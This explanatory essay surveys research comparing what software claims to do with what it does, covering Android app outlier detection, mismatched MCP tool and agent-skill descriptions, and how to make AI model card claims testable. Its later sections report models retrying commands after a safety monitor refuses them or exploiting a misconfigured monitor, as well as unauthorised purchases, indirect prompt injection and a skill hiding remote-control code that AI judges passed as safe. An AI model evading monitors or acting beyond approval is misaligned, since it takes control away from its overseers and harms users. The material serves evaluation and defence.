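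Unusual behaviour can also be harmless and fully disclosed. CHABADA flagged SoundCloud mainly because it records audio, although the app's description explained that users could record their own music. It flagged Llama, an app that changes ringtones according to place and time, because few personalisation apps read the location and calendar. Someone who read either description would understand why the app needed this access. CHABADA uses the description only to choose a cluster, so it doesn't check whether the description explains the behaviour.

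*A First Look at Android Applications in Google Play related to Covid-19* (2020) shows how easy it is to read too much into an outlier. CHABADA flagged apps for tracking the spread of the disease because they used the phone's vibration and media player functions. In a cluster of data-collection apps, it flagged those that did not use Bluetooth. The researchers found no sign that the Covid apps leaked sensitive data, and no antivirus engine flagged them, but they still concluded that several apps' descriptions did not match their expected behaviour. The outliers show only that these apps differed from others in their clusters, since an app can leave out Bluetooth without contradicting a description that never mentions it.

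*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method outside Android, to 1,069 apps that connect to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software for organisations. The researchers sorted the apps into 24 topics and used three outlier detectors to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three detectors agreed that 139 apps (13%) were outliers. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, whether the permissions of the most and least unusual apps suited their descriptions.

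Two apps described as notification tools, HubSpot and Applauz, asked to read conversations in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. GPT-5.2 judged this access risky and inconsistent with their descriptions. The outlier detectors did not flag either app because many notification apps asked for the same access. They flagged Brochesia, which helps on-site workers solve technical problems, because all of its permissions applied only to the team that installed it. Security experts would prefer such narrow permissions, but few developers used them.

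Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps and say that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, but their notes on the individual apps support this for only four. Of the other four, two had suitably narrow permissions, one had too few for its stated purpose, and one had broad permissions that they thought its purpose could justify.

### How many warnings would be right

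Gorla and colleagues also tested CHABADA as a malware detector, using a published collection of more than 1,200 malicious apps. The collection had no app descriptions, but many of the apps were altered copies of legitimate ones, so the researchers searched Google Play for the originals and used their descriptions. They found usable English descriptions for 172 apps. The test therefore covers attackers who hide malicious code in a copy of someone else's app. An attacker who also writes the description could choose one that makes the code look normal.

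The researchers trained the support vector machines on 90% of the supposedly benign apps in each cluster, then tested them on the remaining 10% and the malicious apps. They repeated this ten times with different groups. On average, CHABADA detected 96.5 of the 172 malicious apps (56%) and wrongly flagged 353.9 of about 2,238 benign ones (16%).

Grouping the apps by Google Play category instead of by topic reduced detection to 47%, while the share of benign apps flagged stayed at 16%. With all the apps in one cluster, detection fell to 24%, and the share of benign apps flagged was 15%. But the single-cluster version learned from the words in the descriptions as well as the API calls, so the lack of clusters may not explain the whole drop.

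CHABADA raised 450.4 flags on average (96.5 + 353.9), of which 21% were right. But malicious apps made up 7% of the test, and they may be much rarer in a store. Suppose a store has 10,000 apps and 1% of them are malicious:

- CHABADA catches 56 of the 100 malicious apps.
- It also flags about 1,565 of the 9,900 benign apps.
- Of the 1,621 flagged apps, 56 are malicious, or about 3.5%.

A reviewer would have to inspect about 29 flagged apps to find one malicious app, compared with 100 apps chosen at random. At the speed of the earlier manual check, inspecting all the flagged apps would take about 57 hours, or an hour for each malicious app found. An app store might think that worthwhile for catching new kinds of malware. But if a phone showed its owner every warning, 96 out of 100 would be false, and most people would soon ignore them.

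The real share of useful flags may be somewhat higher. Before the malware test, the researchers removed the 42 apps they had already judged malicious, but they had not inspected most of the apps they counted as benign. Some of the supposed false alarms were probably apps with undeclared advertising libraries.

Checks like TAPVerifier's can also remove false alarms. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2017) report in *Enhancing the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity* that using privacy policies and bytecode together removed up to 59.4% of false alarms from tools such as AutoCog and CHABADA. If CHABADA's false alarms fell by 59.4% and it still caught the same malicious apps, about 8% of the apps it flagged would be malicious in a store where 1% of all apps were.

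### The extended version

*Mining Android Apps for Anomalies* (Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues, 2014) reports much better results from a revised CHABADA. With one setting, it caught 73.7% of the malicious apps and flagged 11% of the benign ones. With another, it caught 81% and flagged 19%. If 1% of apps were malicious, about 6% of the apps flagged with the first setting would be malicious, and about 4% with the second.

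The researchers kept the same topics and clusters but changed how they looked for outliers. The original tool treated every sensitive API alike, even though almost every app connects to the internet and very few send text messages. The new one gives each API a weight:

weight = log(number of apps in the cluster ÷ number of apps in the cluster that call the API)

Using natural logarithms, an API that 900 apps call in a cluster of 1,000 gets a weight of 0.1, while one that 10 apps call gets 4.6. The revised tool ranks outliers by each app's average distance from the five apps most like it. A reviewer can also see which calls contributed most to an app's score.

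For example, the official app of the New York Jets, an American football team, was an outlier among sports apps, mainly because it could monitor GPS status, switch Wi-Fi on or off, send text messages and run system commands. Its description advertised check-ins at the stadium and live video over the stadium's Wi-Fi network, which might well explain the location and Wi-Fi calls, but nothing in it clearly explains the text messages. A reviewer with the list of calls could dismiss the location and Wi-Fi calls and concentrate on the rest.

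Malware detection improved most from removing outliers before training the support vector machines, so that the boundary enclosed only typical apps. With the other settings unchanged, this raised detection from 60.9% to 75.2%, but it also raised the share of benign apps flagged from 13% to 15%.

The researchers also removed these outliers from the test, which makes the false-alarm rates look lower than they are. The benign apps in the test had already passed one check for unusual behaviour, but the malicious apps had not. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that the removed apps fall into a "grey area", where CHABADA flags them as suspicious but doesn't classify them as malicious. A store would still have to decide what to do with them. If a fifth of benign apps were in the grey area and the store reviewed them all, it would examine 29% of its benign apps instead of 11%. If 1% of the store's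 apps were malicious, about 2.5% of the reviewed apps would be malicious, a smaller share than with the original tool.

The extended paper also helps explain the original 16% false-alarm rate. One setting of the support vector machine limits the share of training apps that may fall outside the boundary, and the researchers set this limit to 15% in the original test. The false-alarm rate therefore depended largely on that setting, and CHABADA could flag roughly one app in seven even in a cluster where every developer was honest.

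### Newer apps and better clusters

Some of CHABADA's errors occur because an app's description leads it to put the app in the wrong cluster, so it compares the app's code with that of apps of a different kind. It put SlideIT, a keyboard app, among the language apps because more than half of the description was about the languages it supported. It put a racing game in the same cluster for a similar reason, and a hamster game among religious wallpapers.

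In *Revisiting Android App Categorization*, Alecci and Bissyandé (2023) tested whether better clusters would help. Their team sorted 5,000 apps by hand into 50 classes, such as calculators and weather apps. They also showed why store categories make poor clusters. Google Play's "House and Home", for example, contains both apps for renting a flat and apps for controlling smart devices.

The team's own clustering method used an OpenAI model to convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Its clusters scored 0.91 for agreement with the classes made by hand, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That was 32% higher than the score for CHABADA's clusters. The researchers then trained CHABADA on 4,500 of the apps and tested it on the other 500 and on 500 malicious apps. Replacing its original clusters with the new ones raised the share of malicious apps it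 caught from 19.6% to 30.8% and lowered the share of benign apps it flagged from 13.6% to 8.0%. CHABADA still missed more than two-thirds of the malicious apps, even though the new clusters closely matched the classes made by hand. Many malicious apps evidently use the same sensitive APIs as benign ones of the same kind.

Ranaweera and Seneviratne (2025), in *BERTDetect*, used the same collection of benign apps and 224 of the malicious ones. They replaced CHABADA's topics and clusters with BERTopic, a newer topic model based on a neural network. Their tool grouped a malicious bridal make-up app with photo and make-up apps, whereas CHABADA had grouped it with mathematics and unit-conversion apps. Their tool caught 50.9% of the malicious apps, compared with 31.3% for CHABADA, but also flagged slightly more of the benign ones.

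The last column of the table shows what share of flags would be right if 1% of apps were malicious.

| Test | Method | Malicious apps caught | Benign apps flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorla and colleagues | One cluster | 24% | 15% | 1.6% |
| | Store categories | 47% | 16% | 2.9% |
| | CHABADA | 56% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues (grey area left out) | Fewer false alarms | 74% | 11% | 6.3% |
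| | More detections | 81% | 19% | 4.2% |
| Alecci and Bissyandé | CHABADA | 20% | 14% | 1.4% |
| | OpenAI-based clusters | 31% | 8% | 3.7% |
| Ranaweera and Seneviratne | No clusters | 71% | 44% | 1.6% |
| | CHABADA | 31% | 16% | 1.9% |
| | BERTDetect | 51% | 18% | 2.8% |

CHABADA did much worse in both later tests than in the original one. In the later tests, it had about a fifth as many apps to learn from, and the malicious apps had their own pages on Google Play. Either difference could explain part of the drop. The two later results also differ (20% and 31%), even though the benign apps came from the same collection, so none of these percentages should be taken as a fixed property of the method.

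Clustering is still justified, though it helped in different ways in different tests. In the original test, it more than doubled detection without many more false alarms. In Ranaweera and Seneviratne's test, it reduced detection from 71% to 51% but cut false alarms from 44% to 18%. *AnFlo* (2018) grouped apps by topic and compared how they moved sensitive data. Without the groups, only four apps stood out, and the topic-based version had already found all four. Mixing different kinds of apps made the differences between them less noticeable.

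### What a list of API calls leaves out

CHABADA analyzes an app's code without running it. It can find a call that retrieves the phone number, but it can't determine whether the app ever makes that call, or whether the number then leaves the phone. For the London Restaurants app, CHABADA only flagged the unusual calls, and the researchers had to find out where the data went.

CHABADA may also miss calls made by native code, which runs outside the Android bytecode that Gorla and colleagues analysed. Like TAPVerifier, it can miss calls that an app creates while it runs. Gorla and colleagues also relied on another team's list of which APIs need which permissions, and that list was already two years old.

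Their rule for counting calls has another gap. The researchers ignored a call unless the manifest requested the matching permission, hoping to exclude code in third-party libraries that the app itself doesn't use. But an app inherits the permissions of an advertising library it includes, so the library's calls can count as the app's own. This helped the researchers, since many of the malicious apps they found were spying through such libraries. It also means CHABADA can't distinguish a developer who wrote code to collect phone numbers from one who added a library without checking what it did.

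## Checking the descriptions of tools that AI agents use

An AI agent that looks up the weather or places an order usually does so through a tool, a small program that the agent's language model can call. The model chooses a tool from the developer's short description without seeing the code, much as a phone user chooses an app from its store page. In 2026, several research groups compared tool descriptions with the tools' code, and some cited the Android research as a forerunner.

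### How a model chooses a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now support it. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language.

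Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, trace what happens when someone uses a tool:

1. The user finds a server in a public registry and adds it to the host, which fetches the descriptions of the server's tools.
2. The user makes a request. The host sends it to the model together with the list of tools and the host's own instructions.
3. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
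4. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write an answer.

The hosts don't independently check the model's choice. By default they ask the user to confirm each call, but they also have an automatic mode that skips this step. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. However, a person who relies on the same inaccurate description as the model will probably approve the call.

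MCP has no equivalent of Android's enforced permissions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, point out that servers typically run on the user's own computer with broad privileges and little isolation. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but under the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), hosts should distrust these labels unless they trust the server. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to restrict the program itself, for example with a sandbox. WHYPER could compare an app's description with a list of enforced permissions, but a checker for MCP tools has no such list and must examine the code.

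### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call a tool inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

- claimed functions ≠ actual functions
- actual effects ⊄ declared effects

A function is what the tool does for whoever calls it. An effect is something the tool changes, uses up or sends elsewhere while doing it. The symbol ⊄ means that at least one actual effect is missing from the declared ones. The declared functions therefore have to be the same as the actual ones, while the declared effects only have to include all the actual ones. A description that lists deleting files as a possible effect still meets the requirement for effects if the tool never deletes any.

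Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven kinds, four for functions and three for effects. They illustrate them with a tool that searches for files:

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
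| Wrong function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Changed state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the search folder to every user of the computer, then searches |
| Data leak | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to an outside server |

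The kinds overlap. For example, a tool that searches cloud storage has to send the file name to another computer, which could also count as a data leak. What counts as heavy use of resources depends on a threshold that the researchers don't specify. An ambiguous description may not be false, but it gives the model too little information to choose well.

### How DCIChecker compares text and code

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to look for these mismatches in Python servers. It first finds each tool and its description. MCP's Python software kit can take the description from a docstring, which is a comment at the top of a function, so a developer who writes no docstring may unknowingly publish a tool with no description. Of the 19,200 tools the researchers collected, 2,170 had no description.

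DCIChecker then gathers the code that each tool reaches. It starts with the tool's main function and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as making network requests, deleting files and reading environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. It doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, so it can miss what those libraries do.

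Next, it gives the description, the code and the list of seven kinds to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. One prompt casts the model as a specialist in finding consistent pairs and asks whether the text and code agree.
2. A separate prompt casts it as a specialist in finding inconsistent pairs and asks whether they disagree.
3. If the two answers match, including on the kind of mismatch, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, a third prompt presents both sets of reasons and asks for a verdict, with an instruction to disregard trivial differences.

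DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.9%), or 11.2% of the 17,030 that had descriptions. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Overclaims were the most common problem, at 35% of the flagged tools, and the three kinds of undeclared effects together made up 25%. Just 183 servers, each with three or more flagged tools, accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the same habits and templates across a server.

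Some of the mismatches look like simple mistakes. One developer advertised a weather forecast, but the code fetched exchange rates. Others could do real damage. A tool for converting PDF files "locally" uploaded them to an outside service, and a tool for echoing a message added a secret key to its reply. Another tool was described as requiring the user's approval for each order it submitted to a cryptocurrency exchange, but its code submitted orders without approval. A model that relied on this overclaim could have spent the user's money.

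### How many mismatches DCIChecker misses

To measure accuracy, two of the researchers checked 400 tools by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 197 of the tools inconsistent. The team also tested DCIChecker with only one of its two questions.

| Question to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Do the text and code agree? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Do they disagree? | 78.8% | 100% |
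| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Asking about agreement found only 93 of the 197 mismatches. Asking about disagreement found all of them but also flagged 53 of the 203 consistent tools. Arbitration removed at least 45 of these false alarms, but it also caused all five final misses by overturning correct answers to the question about disagreement.

The 97.5% recall is too high an estimate for the whole collection because of how the researchers chose the sample. They took 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. In the collection, however, it had passed about eight times as many tools as it had flagged, so each miss in the sample stands for many more misses than the percentage suggests. The sample can be projected to all the tools with descriptions:

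- Of the 200 flagged tools, 192 were inconsistent. At that rate, about 1,831 of the 1,907 flagged tools are real mismatches.
- Of the 200 passed tools, 5 were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker missed about 378 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed.
- It therefore found about 1,831 of 2,209 mismatches, a recall of 83%.

Five misses are too few for a precise estimate. Using a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, recall could be from about 68% to 94%. The 96% precision doesn't need this correction, because it comes from a random sample of the flagged tools. But Shi and colleagues don't say whether the people who checked the tools already knew DCIChecker's results, which could have influenced their judgments.

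Under the same projection, the question about disagreement looks much worse when used alone. It flagged 250 of the 400 sampled tools, so it must have flagged at least 50 of the 200 that DCIChecker passed. If it flagged that same quarter of all the passed tools, it would add about 3,800 flags, and at most 39% of its flags would be right, instead of 79%. Arbitration is therefore more useful than the table suggests.

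The researchers also tested DCIChecker on 280 artificial mismatches. To make each one, a language model altered a description or code that had matched, and a person picked the best of three versions. Using the question about agreement, DCIChecker found 92% of these, almost twice its recall on real tools. The artificial mismatches were evidently easier to spot, so a checker tested only on them may do much worse in practice.

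### How the wording of a question biases a judge

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two questions to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a prompt seems to suggest. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the prompts differ in more than the question. The first includes an instruction to ignore style, and the second includes one to look for any evidence of a deviation. Either instruction could have shifted the answers.

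A general preference for answering "yes" or "no" is another possible cause, but it doesn't fit the evidence well. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no", whether or not "no" means agreement. With that bias, the question about agreement should have produced too many reports of mismatches, but it produced too few.

Huang (2026) explains in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that just reversing a question can't identify the cause of a yes-no bias, because in a yes/no question the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all change together. Huang separately varied the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels in 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models. The form of the question often biased the answers, in ways that differed between models. Asking the models to reason first changed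 the biases but didn't remove them.

Even rewording a prompt without reversing it can change the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 trials for each. For several questions, the new wording changed the majority verdict. Newer models are also still affected by biasing cues. Across twelve tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An accuracy figure for a language-model judge therefore applies only to the model and prompt that produced it.

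### Agent skills and customised chatbots

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared 49,943 skills with their descriptions, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities such as deleting files or sending passwords over the network. For each skill, code analysis and a language model produced one set of declared capabilities and one set of actual ones. Any capability in only one set counted as a deviation.

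Wu and colleagues found at least one deviation in 80% of skills, or 91% on a broader count. Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they counted different things:

| Study | What the researchers checked | What they mostly left out | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10,240 MCP servers | Overclaims | 14% of servers |
| Shi and colleagues | 17,030 MCP tools with descriptions | Declared effects that never occur | 11% of tools |
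| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 skills | Capabilities outside the list of 29 | 80% of skills |
| Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* | 575 skills | Undeclared behaviour | 67% of skills |

Li and colleagues ignored overclaims because they were looking for hidden dangers, and a missing feature can't be used in an attack. Fan and colleagues wanted to know what makes agents fail at their tasks, so they concentrated on overclaims and contradictions and treated undeclared features as mostly harmless. The order tool that skipped the approval step in its description shows that an overclaim can be a security problem too.

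The accuracy of these figures also varies. Li and colleagues report no precision or recall, and when Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li's method, it found 90 of the 197 real mismatches in the hand-checked sample. Wu and colleagues asked two people whether the recorded evidence supported 150 of their deviations. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported 88% to 98% of those. If the undecided cases count as unsupported, the range falls to 71% to 79%.

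Wu and colleagues attribute 81% of the deviations they classified to oversight and 19% to malice. This split is a rough estimate, because nobody checked the labels by hand and one of the classification rules treats many unused declarations as oversight.

A skill for editing presentations shows why a language model's verdict may need a second check. Its description declared only access to files, but one line of disguised code let someone control the computer remotely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged the skill safe, Sonnet because it considered the skill's capabilities "all necessary for its core functionality". Wu and colleagues caught the skill only because they had added a fixed rule that overrides the model when code analysis finds certain dangerous patterns.

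Actions, which connect customised versions of ChatGPT to outside services, raise a similar problem. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) used an automated method to compare the data that Actions collect with their privacy policies. In a hand check of 113 Actions, the method had 87% precision and 99% recall. But ChatGPT didn't show users which Actions a chatbot contained, so they might not have known that there was a policy to read.

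### What happens when an agent uses a flawed skill

These comparisons don't show whether a mismatch affects an agent's work. Fan and colleagues tested this with 49 tasks, each built around one confirmed mismatch. They gave the tasks to three models without the skill, with the original skill and with a minimally repaired version. A program scored each result by the share of checks it passed.

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Runs that failed because of the mismatch |
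|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 12% |

Even the flawed skills helped all three models. Repairs helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most and DeepSeek-V4-Flash least, although both read the skill in nearly every run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash more often noticed the problem or worked around it. Overclaims caused 41 of the 97 failures that the researchers traced to a mismatch. When the text and code openly contradicted each other, the models usually recovered.

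Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of mismatches in a skill poorly predicts how much harm the skill will do. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because each task targeted a single mismatch, so the number never varied. It does show that the same mismatch can harm one model's work and barely affect another's. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the easiest solution would run into the mismatch, so the failure rates don't show how often mismatches cause failures in ordinary use.

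An agent may also do something harmful that the skill didn't cause. *SkillSentry* (2026) therefore runs the same task with and without the skill in a decoy environment. It first lists what the skill needs for its advertised purpose, and the skill can't add to that list by requesting more access. If the agent goes beyond the list only when it has the skill, the skill is the likely cause.

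## Turning a model card into claims that can be tested

WHYPER's developers could use the permissions in the manifest as their list of things to check. A model card has no such list, so a checker has to make one from the text, splitting up sentences because a sentence can be partly true. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) did this for 48 Hugging Face cards in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They split one sentence about the image generator Stable Diffusion into three items: what type of model it is, that it can generate photo-realistic images, and that it works with any text input. A checker can confirm the first two by looking up the type and seeing a photo-realistic image, but a single prompt the model can't handle would disprove the third.

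The median card yielded 69 items. A 200-page system card would yield far more, so the checker also has to decide which are important enough to test.

### Six kinds of claim

Different kinds of claims need different evidence to refute. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the last comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

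| Kind of claim | Example | What could refute it | Can an outsider get that evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and training | The knowledge cutoff is June 2026 | Training records, or correct answers about later events | Sometimes |
| Score | 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A repeat of the test with a clearly different result | Usually, if the benchmark is public and the model still available |
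| Rate of unwanted behaviour | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | The developer's logs | Rarely |
| Conduct | The model "rarely over-refused benign requests" | Enough harmless requests that it refuses | Yes, by using the model |
| Process | METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment | METR's own account | If the tester is free to publish |
| Intended use | "Particularly well-suited" to advanced coding | Poor results in that use | Yes, but the checker has to decide what counts as poor |

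Training facts are easiest to check when the developer has released the model's files. For the open model BLOOM, Toma and colleagues found a vocabulary size of 250,680 in the paper and 250,880 in the configuration file. With a closed model, an outsider can at least test the cutoff date. If Fable 5.1 correctly described events of July 2026 without searching the web, a June cutoff would be wrong. If it failed to describe an event from May, that would prove little, because a model doesn't learn everything in its training data.

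Some cutoff claims are too vague to test even this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card gives a cutoff of March 2026, then adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. It doesn't name the domains, so almost any gap in the model's knowledge of those 14 months is consistent with the claim.

Outsiders can check one training claim in Anthropic's card. The card says the company's web crawler, ClaudeBot, follows standard practice on robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. A site owner whose server log showed ClaudeBot fetching forbidden pages would have evidence against the claim. For most claims about training data, outsiders have no such records. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that users can't verify a producer's claims when they know little or nothing about where the data came from.

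Rates are difficult to test because they apply to the particular inputs they were measured on. Anthropic's 0.01% refers to its own monitored use of the model and counts only what the monitoring caught. An outsider could find a rate of 1% on other tasks without contradicting it. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that many of its error rates come from deliberately difficult conversations and don't represent ordinary use.

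One counterexample would refute a claim that a model "does not" do something, but developers seldom write so absolutely. "Rarely" implies a rate without giving a number, so the checker has to supply one.

The evidence for process claims is mostly paperwork. OpenAI states that it built one of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training. If so, Astra can't have been trained on that test, but only OpenAI's records could confirm the timing. Claims about named outsiders are easier to check. A day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. A reader with the Eleos report could have found the first discrepancy, but would have needed the transcripts to find the second.

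### A template for a testable claim

A claim is ready for testing when a checker can fill in every part of this sentence:

> *Model version*, run with *test setup* on *population of inputs*, has a *measure* of *threshold*, give or take *tolerance*.

The threshold is the value the card promises or implies. The tolerance is how far a result may miss it before the checker reports a mismatch. The checker should write down both before running any tests, because they may be tempted to adjust them afterwards.

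A model version includes its safeguards as well as its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Anthropic reports 55.8% for one and 60.9% for the other on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Versions also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement came ten weeks after the 5.1 card and reports results on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.1, while the card reports results on OSWorld 2.0. Someone who checks the card using the current model and benchmark may therefore be testing different versions of both.

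Small details of the test setup can change a claim. Anthropic corrected its Claude Fable 5 card because the model did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not "max". Instructions matter even more. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases, but in 8.0% when it had a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) surveyed 101,843 published results and found that many lack such details.

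The same model can look almost invulnerable or merely good, depending on the population of attacks and the measure. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Astra resisted OpenAI's own attacks 99.79% of the time. On a collection from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. The two figures are compatible because the attacks were different and the second measure allows repeated attempts, but a claim that Astra is "robust to prompt injection" could refer to either.

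### Three sentences from 2026 system cards

The sentence about Terminal-Bench is easy to turn into a testable claim. The benchmark has 66 tasks, many in science and engineering, that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic gives the number of runs, the effort setting and the harness, which is the software that passes the model's commands to the computer.

The claim in OpenAI's card that "GPT 6 Astra made no attempts to bypass the monitor" needs more explanation before it can be tested. The monitor is Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each test run starts just after Auto-review has refused a request. The model fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in a badly configured monitor.

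| Part of the claim | Terminal-Bench score | Attempts to bypass the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5.1, final snapshot | GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's system-level safeguards |
| Test setup | Claude Code in "bare" mode, maximum effort, 15 runs per task | Codex, just after a refusal; maximum effort (assumed) |
| Population of inputs | The benchmark's 66 tasks | New office tasks resembling OpenAI's (assumed) |
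| Measure | Average share of runs that succeed | Share of runs with a retry or an exploit |
| Threshold | 55.8% | Below 1% (assumed) |
| Tolerance | 6 points, for a repeat with 5 runs per task | No failures in 300 runs (assumed) |

The 6 points come from the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance if someone repeated the test. Anthropic puts it at 1.6 to 2 points. For Fable 5.1, treating all 990 runs as independent gives √(0.558 × 0.442 ÷ 990), or 1.6 points. A checker who ran each task only five times would have 330 runs and a standard error of 2.7 points. If the two scores differ only by chance, the gap should be less than 1.96 × √(1.6² + 2.7²), or about 6 points, 95% of the time. A repeat that scored below about 50% would therefore count against the claim.

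This tolerance is slightly generous because the repeat uses the same tasks, which removes the variation from choosing different ones. It also seems workable, since the public leaderboard's five-run results for two older Claude models in the same harness differ from Anthropic's own by 0.5 and 2.5 points.

OpenAI's sentence about the monitor is in the past tense and describes its own runs, so strictly only its logs could refute it. Most readers will take it as a statement about how Astra behaves in general. To test that reading, an outsider has to make assumptions about which new tasks to use and how rare attempts must be to count as "no attempts". If Astra then failed, the result would count against the wider reading but wouldn't refute what OpenAI wrote about its own runs. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its runs doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

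The number of runs also matters, but the text around the sentence doesn't give it. After *n* runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying, so 60 clean runs would be enough to show that Astra fails less often. Sol exploited the monitor's configuration in 0.3% of runs, so showing that Astra does this less often would take about 1,000 clean runs.

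OpenAI's statement that Astra "was trained on diverse datasets" specifies a model version and nothing else. "Diverse" could refer to languages, subjects, sources or file types, and the statement doesn't say how much variety would be enough, so even someone with the entire training set couldn't show it to be false. A checker should record it as untestable rather than invent a threshold, because any mismatch would then be with the checker's own definition of "diverse".

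Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 3.7 Flash "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models" is untestable for a different reason. It would be true whether or not the model ever made things up.

### Overclaims, ambiguity and silence

Two of the problems that Shi and colleagues found in tool descriptions, overclaims and ambiguity, are easy to recognise in model cards, sometimes from the card alone. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 "is more capable than Fable 5". The summary table below that sentence shows the newer model ahead in 12 of 14 rows and behind on a health benchmark and a puzzle benchmark. The table supports the claim if "more capable" means better at most things, which is how Anthropic puts it elsewhere in the card, but the claim is an overclaim if it means better at everything.

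OpenAI writes that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better "across all safety evaluations". A few pages later it reports a lower score for Astra on hateful image requests and notes that the drop isn't statistically significant. The two statements conflict only if "all" includes this evaluation and a small drop counts as doing worse. A fair checker would test the reading most favourable to the developer and report the ambiguity separately.

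Omissions from a model card are harder to check because no manifest lists the behaviours that the card ought to cover. When WHYPER finds no explanation for READ_CONTACTS, the checker knows that the app requests access to the address book and that the developer didn't say why. But if a card doesn't mention blackmail, the checker can't tell whether the model ever does it, or whether the developer tested for it and found nothing, found something and left it out, or never thought of it.

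Some omissions from model cards have ordinary explanations. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its cards because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable use, safety policies and further limitations. A program that read only the newer card would wrongly report this information as missing. Even a careful reader of both cards would have to guess whether Google DeepMind rechecked the old limitations on the new model.

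Other omissions are easy to overlook because the card is long. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the security of the surrounding system, such as access controls, logging and isolation. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, records such gaps sensibly. Its entry on a Google agent gives "None found" under sandboxing, which reports the result of a search without claiming that the agent has no sandboxing.

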